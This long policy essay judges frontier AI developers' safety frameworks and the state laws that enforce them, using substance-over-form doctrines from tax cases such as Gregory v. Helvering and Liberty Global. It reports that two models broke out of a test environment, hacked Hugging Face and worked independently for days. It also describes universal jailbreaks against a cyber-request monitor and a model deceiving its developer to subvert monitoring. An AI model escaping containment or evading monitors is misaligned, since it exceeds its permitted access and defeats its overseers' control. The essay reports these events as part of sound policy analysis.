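# Substance over form: judging AI safety commitments with tests from tax, securities and antitrust law

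## What AI developers promise, and what substance over form means

Substance over form is the principle that a court or agency should judge an arrangement by what it does rather than by how its makers label or document it. American courts developed the principle mainly in tax cases, and securities and antitrust law have similar doctrines. In all three fields, people can comply with every word of a rule without serving its purpose. The same problem now arises in artificial intelligence. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, publish policies on how they will handle severe risks, and since January 2026 California has required the largest of them to follow what they publish.

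### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Such a policy is called a safety framework, and most frameworks follow an if-then rule. The developer names a level of dangerous ability, called the capability threshold, and commits to having stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. A safeguard is any measure meant to reduce the risk, such as limits on who may use the model, monitoring of what they ask it, or security around the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run a copy).

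OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives a simple example. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, excerpted its second version in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model counts as "High" in biology and chemistry when it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and OpenAI measures the help against what that person could do with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI promises not to deploy a "High" model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and to keep suitable security controls around it during development. The level above, "Critical", includes models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent. For these models, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release.

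The developer's own employees are the first to decide whether the help is meaningful, whether the test brought out everything the model can do, and whether the remaining risk is small enough. METR examined twelve company policies and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only seven committed the company to drawing out a model's full capabilities in testing. That commitment matters because any model will score below any threshold if the test is weak enough.

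No law required any of this at first. METR proposed the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. In May 2024 sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not do so. They also promised to publish a framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

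The Seoul commitments were voluntary. Each company set its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors", and could change its approach later if it publicly explained the change. Four more companies joined after the original sixteen. Ten months after the Paris summit, METR's list of published policies had entries for ten of the original signatories but none for IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai. The commitments gave no one the power to penalise a company for failing to publish a policy.

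### What the law now requires

Legislatures then wrote much of this practice into law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine bills, codes and proposals up to June 2026 and concludes that the more demanding American proposals failed while modest ones that match industry practice passed. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. A year later he signed the more modest SB 53.

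*California SB 53* (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition covers only harm that comes from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

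A large developer must write and publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects, including its thresholds, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors, its security for unreleased weights, and the risks from models it uses only internally. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new text with a justification within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments and their results.

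The developer must then follow the framework, a requirement that gave company policy legal force. The statute uses the words "implement" and "comply with". A developer that departs from its own framework violates the statute, and the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty.

Two more duties concern what outsiders get to know. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the events that count as critical involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. One does not: a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer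 also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not make one about its compliance with its framework. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. (California's older unfair-competition law also reaches misleading business claims, and the state cites it in the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI.)

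SB 53 is in force, though the federal government opposes it. CSIS describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and a March 2026 White House request for a national law to override them. Congress has not passed such a law.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), shares much of its wording with California's law. Unlike California's law, it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, gives them 72 hours instead of 15 days to report incidents, and lets a new office within the Department of Financial Services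 make further rules.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the state's act also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duty to have a framework starts a year later. An annual audit by an independent third party, the requirement that sets Illinois apart, also starts a year later. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and developer from holding a financial interest in each other and forbids the developer to make the fee depend on the result.

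In the European Union, the AI Act sets the binding duties, and the code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. That chapter's first commitment, reproduced on the website *AI Act Documents*, is to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers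 from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

### The developer writes the rule

Under all three American laws, the developer writes the rule it must then follow. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework has to address, but it sets no minimum safeguard and no level of danger at which a company must stop. The thresholds are the ones "used by the large frontier developer".

There is a serious argument for letting AI companies design their own risk management. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust but Verify* that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise, and that the technology moves fast enough for a premature rule to entrench a bad policy. California therefore leaves companies to do this and disclose the evidence for their approach, and has government bodies check their claims.

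But the arrangement rewards vagueness. The Attorney General has something to enforce if a developer writes that it will release no model above a stated test score until an outside laboratory has tried and failed to break its safeguards, but very little if the developer writes only about measures it may take. Some real frameworks come close to this. In the version that METR excerpted, xAI's framework outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". A developer can also replace a strict commitment with a loose one, provided it publishes the new text and a justification in time, and the statute sets no standard for how good the justification must be.

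The other regimes close parts of this gap. New York's "in detail" requirement and its rule-making office could force developers to make vague frameworks specific. An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer did what it wrote. That is a real gain, but the audit covers compliance and internal controls, so a developer with weak thresholds could pass. The EU code regulates content more closely by requiring signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so that a company always has a further threshold to apply.

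### Mrs Gregory's reorganisation

The leading American case on substance over form is *Gregory v. Helvering*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1935. Evelyn Gregory owned all the shares of the United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares of the Monitor Securities Corporation. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. Ordinarily, United Mortgage would have given her the shares as a dividend, and she would have owed dividend tax on their full value. She would owe less tax on a capital gain, because the rate was lower and applied only to the profit over cost.

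Under the Revenue Act of 1928, a shareholder owed no tax on receiving stock that a corporation distributed as part of a "reorganization". One of the act's definitions of that term covered a corporation transferring all or part of its assets to another corporation that the first corporation or its stockholders controlled immediately afterwards. Congress meant this to let businesses change their corporate structure without paying tax on gains that existed only on paper. Mrs Gregory took four steps to qualify for this exemption.

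1. On September 18, 1928 she set up a new company in Delaware, the Averill Corporation. It was a valid corporation under state law.
2. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all of its own stock to her. A corporation had transferred part of its assets, and its only stockholder controlled the recipient immediately afterwards, which is what the definition asked for. On the words of the act, her Averill stock came to her free of tax.
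3. On September 24 Averill dissolved and handed her the Monitor shares. The act treated what a shareholder received in a liquidation as payment for her stock, so any profit was a capital gain.
4. She sold the Monitor shares at once for $133,333.33 and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88.

Averill did no other business, and nobody had ever intended it to. Still, every document accurately recorded something that had happened.

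The tax authorities treated the transaction as a dividend. The Board of Tax Appeals, which heard the case first, sided with Mrs Gregory because it thought courts should read such a carefully drafted statute literally. Judge Learned Hand wrote the federal appeals court's opinion reversing that decision, and the Supreme Court agreed with him. Justice George Sutherland accepted that taxpayers may reduce or avoid tax "by means which the law permits". He then asked whether what Mrs Gregory had done, apart from her motive, was what the statute intended, and concluded that it was not. The statute meant the reorganisation of a business, but no business had changed; a company had existed for six days to transfer shares from one owner to another. Sutherland wrote that accepting this as a reorganisation would "exalt artifice above reality".

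Mrs Gregory lost because her transaction, apart from the tax saving, had nothing in it that fit the statute's term "reorganization", not because she wanted to pay less tax. The consequence was fairly mild. The Court disregarded the form she had used, and she owed the tax on the dividend she had in substance received.

Substance over form fits AI commitments imperfectly. Congress wrote the rule at issue in *Gregory*, so the Court could ask what Congress meant the rule to do. But the company whose conduct is in question writes its own safety framework, and it can always say that it intended no more than it wrote. SB 53 partly addresses this by defining a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Under that definition, the legislature sets the purpose of the framework, even though the developer writes the details.

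### Evasion, avoidance and hollow compliance

Mrs Gregory could have sold the Monitor shares and left the sale off her tax return. That would have been evasion, which means breaking a rule, usually while hiding it. She could also have sold her shares in United Mortgage itself and paid only the tax on a capital gain. The authorities would have had no complaint, because she would really have parted with her company. That would have been avoidance in the proper sense, the lawful arranging of one's affairs. Instead, she chose hollow compliance, which means meeting the letter of a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. Tax lawyers often call this "avoidance" too, which blurs the line that the Court drew.

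The same three possibilities exist for an AI developer. A framework might require a test for biological risk before every release, and extra safeguards for any model above the threshold. A company that finds its model above the threshold and releases it without the safeguards has broken the rule. A company that keeps its model below the threshold by removing the most dangerous biology from the training data has complied with the rule and roughly served its purpose. A third company runs the test under a time limit so short that no model could show what it can do, records the result as "below threshold", and so doesn't have to add safeguards. If its framework is one of those without a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities, the company may not have broken any written commitment.

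Other cases are harder to sort. A developer might raise a threshold a month before a release, saying that new research has shown the old one to be too cautious. This could be an honest correction, of the kind the Seoul signatories expressly allowed for, or it could be a device like the Averill Corporation. The answer depends on the timing, the reasons the company had for the change before it needed to justify it, and what else changed along with the threshold, rather than on the text of the framework.

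Anyone who judges an AI commitment, whether in a court, a regulator's office or an audit firm, or only as a reader of the company's website, has to establish facts of that kind. The questions come in roughly this order:

1. What did the developer promise, and where did its wording leave it room?
2. When is literal performance not enough, and which of the developer's separate steps belong together?
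3. What lies behind the names that the developer gives to its models, tests and releases?
4. Did the commitment change what the company did, and did the company have a reason for its arrangements other than escaping the rule?
5. Who can actually stop a release?
6. Do the company's public claims match its practice?
7. What evidence would answer these questions, and who is able to get it?
8. Are the penalties large enough, and likely enough, to alter a company's behaviour?
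9. How much should lawmakers fix in advance, and how much should they leave to judgement after the fact?

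## Reading a safety commitment: what it requires

Many sentences in safety frameworks are worded so that nothing a developer does would count as breaking them, and they often appear right beside sentences that a developer could break. To tell the two apart, a reader has to work out who must act, what triggers the duty, by when they must act, and who decides whether the duty has been triggered.

### Taking a clause apart

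In one of the firmer promises in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it will not release a model that reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry until its safeguards against misuse meet a "High standard". The actor, the trigger and the deadline are clear, but OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met. A Safety Advisory Group made up of OpenAI's own leaders assesses whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group, makes the final decision and can act without the group's advice, though the board of directors may reverse the result. The High standard adds little, because it only requires sufficiently minimising the risk, and OpenAI calls its list of possible safeguards illustrative. OpenAI would plainly break this promise if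 it released a High model with no safeguards, but an outsider would struggle to prove a breach if the safeguards were weak.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) state their conclusion in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. The framework's text supports them on safeguards, since one person may accept whatever risk remains. But OpenAI did bind itself to a procedure, under which every model the framework covers must go through a set of automated tests before deployment and the advisory group must receive a report of the results.

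Some wording binds a company even less. A company that says it "may consider" pausing development keeps its word whether it pauses, considers pausing but continues, or never considers it at all. A company that promises to act "as appropriate" does commit to something, but it decides when to act and how much to do, and it can decide to do nothing. "Where feasible" and "if we deem" have the same effect.

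OpenAI's clause on outside testing of its safeguards shows how to repair such wording. If OpenAI deems that a release warrants such testing, and if high-quality testing is available, it will work with third parties, and it "may seek this out in particular" for High models. OpenAI judges both conditions, there is no deadline, and no result would oblige it to do anything. A testable version might read:

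> Before OpenAI gives anyone outside the company access to a model it treats as High, an organisation in which it has no financial interest will spend at least 200 hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. If the testers find one method that works on most of the harmful requests they try, OpenAI will not release the model until it has fixed the fault and the same testers have failed to repeat the attack. On the day of release, OpenAI will publish the organisation's name, the hours it spent testing and its findings.

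The rewritten clause would have held back a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, reports that testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the monitor that screens for dangerous cyber requests. They found six "universal jailbreaks", methods that worked on all six of the sample requests OpenAI had given them. Separately, the UK AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to write a single message that got through on 78% of a set of prohibited requests, with up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI promised to fix the six jailbreaks but judged that they should not block the release, a choice its actual clause left to OpenAI.

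That might not have been the better outcome. OpenAI was also relying on account bans and identity checks, which the rewritten clause leaves out, and the 200-hour figure is arbitrary. A precise promise will sometimes require the wrong thing, which gives developers a legitimate reason to prefer loose ones.

Precision also doesn't settle every dispute. Gallagher gives an example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written on behalf of the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. xAI had promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The number in the policy made the conflict visible at once, but the company could still dispute which models it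 covered. Google, by contrast, promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and an outsider can't say what score would meet that description.

### How much the published frameworks promise

The most comprehensive attempt to grade this wording comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, the text it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

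Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%. For each practice counted in that 54%, at least one company has already put the promise in writing, which partly answers the reasonable objection that a field this young shouldn't be held to the standards of nuclear power. The gap between the combined best score and the median was widest in governance, where the scores were 75% and 20%, and companies could close much of it by copying one another. In risk analysis the scores were 39% and 17%, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do some of that work.

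The wording was vaguest on the decisions that matter most. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps like pausing development, and often did not make clear who would make the final decision. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many relied on words like "severe" without any measurable condition. Several measured their own risk against their competitors', so the standard could fall for everyone at once. OpenAI has a clause of this kind that lets it relax a safeguard if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks serve better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

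These scores measure what companies write, which the researchers acknowledge may not match what the companies do. They also acknowledge that they recorded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A careless company that adopts a good template could score well while a careful one with cautious lawyers scores badly. A regulator can learn from a score of 18% how little it could enforce, but almost nothing about how dangerous the company's models are.

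The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on their testing and transparency as well as their policies, so its results are not an update of SaferAI's percentages. It describes Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed, but recommends that the company restore the pause commitment it had weakened and replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. So even Anthropic, which had SaferAI's highest score, still had thresholds that outsiders found hard to test.

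### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. It had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests. OpenAI was not certain that the model had High capability, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out.

For each threshold, a table in the framework has one column for the dangerous capability, one for the risk it creates, and one for the safeguards OpenAI will require. For High cyber capability, the safeguards column includes protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and internal deployment means use by OpenAI's own staff. The safeguards column contains no further condition, but the risk column mentions one. There OpenAI explains that models able to get around its technical controls could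 damage its ability to track every other risk, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported The Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" because the model had shown no long-range autonomy in proxy tests and the company's internal experts had confirmed this. OpenAI had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" in the system card. It explained that it had meant to require these safeguards for a High cyber model only if the model also has long-range autonomy, and that it would make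 this explicit in a future version of the framework. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI had begun monitoring its staff's use of internal models five months earlier. But the monitor reviewed a model's actions only afterwards. OpenAI conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment, so its defence depended on the wording of the commitment.

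Most of the outsiders who commented found the text clear. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* and reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had found the company's explanations unconvincing.

All of them were writing after the accusation. A post written ten months before it is better evidence that OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity in 2026. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the AI safety analyst Zach Stein-Perlman listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability, but added the word "probably". He thought long-range autonomy might be the crucial trigger, and called the framework unclear on the point. He was also critical of the company, describing it in the same post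 as very untrustworthy on safety.

Still, the text supports the Midas Project's reading. In an appendix, OpenAI lists the arguments it could use to show that it has dealt with misalignment risk, and the first is that the model lacks autonomous capability. OpenAI would not need that argument if models without autonomy were exempt from misalignment safeguards. It makes sense only if the duty applies to every High cyber model and a lack of autonomy is one way to satisfy it. On that reading, OpenAI could have met its commitment by presenting the evidence on autonomy in a safeguards report and having the advisory group judge it.

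The strongest counterargument is that OpenAI called its safeguards "risk-specific". If the risk in the middle column requires autonomy, a safeguard against it serves no purpose when autonomy is missing.

Mowshowitz also argued that OpenAI fails even under its own reading of the commitment. The company admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. On cyber capability it had treated uncertainty as a reason to assume the worst, but on autonomy it did the opposite. The system card contains evidence both for and against long-range autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, which OpenAI took as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it make progress on hard tasks over tens of hours. But the simulated networks had no realistic defences, and the model solved none of the challenges in a separate set of multi-stage attack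 scenarios built by the security firm Irregular. This evidence doesn't show that the model had long-range autonomy, but it is too thin to rule it out, as the standard OpenAI had used for cyber capability would require.

### Whose meaning counts

Unlike the Court in *Gregory*, a judge in this dispute could not ask what Congress had meant, because OpenAI wrote the clause. On the day it released the model, OpenAI told the public that it had intended less than the clause's words suggested. Both readings of the cyber row serve, to some degree, the general purpose that SB 53 gives to frameworks, so a judge would need some other way to choose between them.

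Contract law has a rule called *contra proferentem*, Latin for "against the one who puts it forward". When a term has two reasonable meanings and the ordinary methods of interpretation have not settled which applies, the court adopts the one less favorable to the party who wrote it. That party could have written more clearly and should not benefit from failing to. Courts use the rule most readily against insurers and others who write standard terms that the customer can only accept or refuse. The public is in a similar position with a safety framework because it had no part in drafting it. Under this rule, OpenAI would have been required to provide the safeguards.

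The analogy is weak in one respect, because a framework is not a contract with the public, and under SB 53 the state would be seeking a penalty. Courts are wary of punishing anyone under an unclear rule, and OpenAI could argue that doubt should count in its favour. That principle mainly protects people from unclear rules that somebody else wrote, but OpenAI wrote this one. In the system card for an earlier model, *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, it had also predicted that its models would cross the High cyber threshold "in the near future", so it had warning that the clause would soon matter and could have corrected the text then.

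A more serious problem is that reading ambiguity against the drafter would push other developers who feared the rule toward wording such as "may consider". The rule can make an ambiguous promise strict, but it has no effect on that phrase, which is clear and promises nothing. Mowshowitz made a related complaint about SB 53, that it punishes OpenAI for making good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. The rule works well only where the law also requires commitments to have some minimum content.

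A court could instead ask what a reasonable member of the public would have understood. This test suits a document that a company publishes to gain trust, and OpenAI wrote that it wanted the public, governments and its industry peers to be able to trust it to follow the framework. Under this test, OpenAI's own note counts against the company, because it admitted that the wording "could give the impression" that any internal deployment of a High cyber model required the safeguards. Stein-Perlman's "probably" shows that a careful reader could have doubts, though he leaned towards the stricter meaning.

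The best evidence is what the company said before it knew which meaning would suit it. In 2025 OpenAI listed long-range autonomy among its "research categories", a group for capabilities that it could not yet measure rigorously or that posed no direct risk by themselves. It added that "as this category matures" it would decide how autonomy should affect its safeguards, including those for internal deployment. If OpenAI still had to decide this, it had probably not already made autonomy the condition for its misalignment safeguards. The inference is not certain, because the same entry calls for a misalignment report when a model has High capabilities, which could mean a model that also has autonomy. Internal records could settle the question, since OpenAI promised to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning. A 2025 record of the group applying the autonomy condition would be strong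 evidence in the company's favour.

Once a company has explained its wording, others can hold it to the explanation. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* that the models had apparently worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said this looked like the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had judged absent in February, and asked where the safeguards were now.

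The same incident exposed another doubtful phrase. OpenAI had promised to halt development of any model that reached the Critical cyber threshold until the company had specified adequate safeguards. One route to that threshold is the ability to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought the models had probably crossed it, but conceded that the phrase might require more serious flaws than the ones they had used. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the threshold applied, and promised a technical report after its review. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by August the company was preparing a new version of the framework. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated a model as Critical for the first time. It summarised the threshold as finding and exploiting unknown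 flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, and left out the words about severity. If OpenAI later argues that a model falls short of Critical because the flaws it exploits are too minor, that summary will be evidence against the company.

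## When literal compliance is not enough

Once a judge knows what a rule's words require, the judge has two decisions to make before applying any test of substance. The first is whether to look behind the paperwork at all, since some rules require only the right paperwork. The second is which steps to judge together, since a step that looks ordinary by itself may look different as part of a plan. Tax judges have argued about both for decades. Two recent rulings, *Patel v. Commissioner* in November 2025 and *Liberty Global v. United States* in April 2026, are hard to reconcile.

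The same decisions arise for AI commitments because Anthropic and OpenAI each publish two safety documents, a voluntary one and one written to satisfy SB 53. California can penalise a company for departing from the SB 53 document. If a company breaks a promise, the consequences may depend on which document contains the promise and whether a court would read the two documents as one.

### The three step-transaction tests

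Under the step-transaction doctrine, courts treat formally separate steps as one transaction when the steps belong together. They use three tests to decide whether steps belong together.

The binding commitment test asks whether a person who took one step was already legally bound to take the next. Suppose an inventor transfers a patent to a new company in exchange for all its shares. She owes no tax on her gain if she controls at least 80% of the company immediately after the exchange. If she had already signed a contract to sell half the shares to an investor the following week, a court would treat the exchange and the sale as one transaction and find that she never had control. If she only hoped to find a buyer, the court would judge the exchange by itself.

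Under the mutual interdependence test, the court asks whether a step would have been pointless without the others. For example, a buyer might want a company's factories but not its shops, so the company moves the shops into a new company, gives its shareholders the new company's shares and merges with the buyer a month later. The court treats the separation as part of the merger if the owners would have had no reason to separate the shops otherwise. If they had planned for years to run the shops separately, the court treats the separation as its own transaction.

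Under the end result test, courts look at what people intended from the start. American law lets a person give each recipient a limited sum every year free of gift tax. A father might give that sum to his daughter and the same sum to his brother, who passes it on to her a week later. The brother signed nothing and could have kept the money. But if the two men always meant the daughter to have both sums, a court would treat both as gifts from her father.

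The binding commitment test is the hardest for the tax authorities to meet, because a careful adviser can leave the last step unsigned. The end result test covers the most transactions, but it requires evidence of what people planned. Whichever test they use, courts combine or ignore actual steps but generally refuse to invent new ones.

### Project Soy

Liberty Global, Inc., an American telecommunications company with a British parent, held a majority stake in the Belgian group Telenet. In December 2018 it sold that stake to its parent at a gain of $2.4 billion, after three preparatory steps meant to make the gain tax-free. The company called the plan Project Soy.

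The plan used a gap in the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017. When an American company sells a foreign subsidiary, tax law treats the gain as a dividend, up to the amount of the subsidiary's earnings. The act lets the seller deduct that dividend, so the more earnings Telenet had, the less tax Liberty Global would owe. The act also created a yearly tax on foreign subsidiaries' earnings, and Congress meant the deduction only for earnings exempt from that tax. But the yearly tax applied only if an American shareholder owned the subsidiary on the last day of its tax year. A company could therefore create earnings in a subsidiary, sell it before that day, escape the yearly tax and still use the earnings to claim the deduction.

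In *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado and five neighbouring states, describes the steps, which all took place within four days. Telenet consisted of a holding company and an operating company beneath it.

1. On December 26 the operating company reduced the recorded value of its shares by $4.6 billion, which gave the holding company a claim against it for money.
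2. The holding company bought a financing company from the operating company for $4. For American tax purposes, the financing company's loans to the operating company now belonged to the holding company.
3. The operating company replaced some of its common stock with debt and debt-like shares, and changed its legal form under Belgian law. American tax law had treated it as a branch of the holding company and now treated it as a separate corporation. On paper, the holding company had exchanged a whole telecommunications business for new securities, at a gain of $4.6 billion.
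4. On December 28 a Liberty Global subsidiary sold its stake in the holding company to the British parent for a $3.2 billion note.

According to the trial court, the three preparatory steps manufactured $4.8 billion of earnings, enough for Liberty Global to treat its entire $2.4 billion gain as a deductible dividend.

The company's executives knew the Treasury might close the gap with a rule retroactive to January 2018, and the Treasury did so. Liberty Global at first followed the rule, reported almost $2 billion of the new earnings for the yearly tax and paid. Two months later it filed an amended return that ignored the rule, then sued for a refund of nearly $110 million. The trial court struck the rule down because the Treasury had issued it without first inviting public comment. The government then had to rely on the economic substance doctrine, which denies tax benefits to a transaction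 that changes nothing meaningful apart from tax or has no substantial non-tax purpose.

Liberty Global admitted that the preparatory steps failed on both counts but argued that the doctrine did not apply, because the steps were "basic business transactions" such as forming a corporation or choosing how tax law should classify it. Businesses routinely make such choices for tax reasons, and courts usually accept them.

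Judge Murphy, writing for the majority, rejected this and judged the series as a whole. The statute defines a transaction to include "a series of transactions", and Liberty Global had admitted that it probably would not have taken the preparatory steps if it had not been planning the sale. Project Soy as a whole was not a basic business transaction, whatever the status of each step alone. Murphy warned that if courts judged each step separately, advisers could protect any scheme by including an ordinary step.

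That reasoning closely resembles the mutual interdependence test, but neither court ruled on the step-transaction doctrine, which the government had offered as an alternative argument. The trial court judged the steps together but cancelled only some of them. It disregarded the three preparatory steps, which eliminated the manufactured earnings, and kept the sale, which made the $2.4 billion taxable. Liberty Global objected that the court should disregard every step or none, but it raised the point too late for the appeals court to consider.

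Judge Eid dissented. She would have applied the doctrine only where a tax provision itself depends on economic reality or the taxpayer's motive. "Reorganization" in *Gregory* was such a term, as are "loss" and "indebtedness". The date of a company's sale is not, and in her view Liberty Global avoided the tax because of that date. She pointed out that the government would have taxed the new earnings as real if Liberty Global had still held Telenet on December 31, and asked how they could be artificial on December 28.

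A good answer to her question is that the earnings would probably never have existed without the early sale, but only someone who judges the steps together can give it. Eid recognised the connection. A judge who asks whether a scheme defeated Congress's purpose has reason to look at the whole scheme. If the question is instead whether a particular provision depends on economic reality, the judge will take the provisions and steps one at a time.

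Liberty Global asked all the Tenth Circuit's active judges to rehear the case. The court refused in August 2026 (*Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States*, 2026), but three of the twelve judges, including Eid, voted to rehear it.

### When form should count

The disagreement was over the word "relevant". When Congress put the economic substance doctrine into the tax code in 2010, it limited the test to "any transaction to which the economic substance doctrine is relevant" and told courts to decide relevance as if the new provision did not exist. Eid noted that this gave courts little help, because no earlier decision had used the word in this way.

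In *Patel*, the United States Tax Court ruled unanimously that a court must decide separately whether the economic substance doctrine is relevant to a transaction before applying it. Baker McKenzie's *Tax Court holds that relevancy determination is required to apply Section 7701(o)* (2025) describes the case. The Patels had deducted payments to "captive" insurers, insurance companies set up to cover their own owners. The court had already decided that the payments did not buy real insurance, and now had to decide whether the Patels also owed a penalty for a transaction without economic substance. It reasoned that if failing the substance test were enough to make the doctrine relevant, Congress's words about relevance would have no effect.

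To decide whether the doctrine was relevant, the judges looked for earlier cases like the Patels'. They found a 1995 appeals court decision about a similar insurance arrangement and saw no reason to treat the Patels differently. They held that the doctrine was relevant and that the payments failed the test, so the Patels lost. The court did not say how it would treat an arrangement that had no close precedent.

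In Liberty Global's case, the Tenth Circuit called the dispute over whether a separate finding is necessary "a red herring". It considered the doctrine relevant because the company had used the tax code mechanically to obtain a benefit that Congress did not intend. Law firms disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Davis Polk sees a tension with *Patel* and finds little useful guidance in the ruling. Miller & Chevalier, which had filed a brief on Liberty Global's side, reads it narrowly because the majority never endorsed the trial court's view that no separate finding is necessary. Baker McKenzie (2026), which had filed a brief in support of neither side, complains that recent decisions, including *Patel*, are turning a narrow doctrine into something like a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets an authority disregard arrangements made to escape a rule. The tax blog post *Liberty Global's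 Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026) defends the majority and calls the company's steps "farcical".

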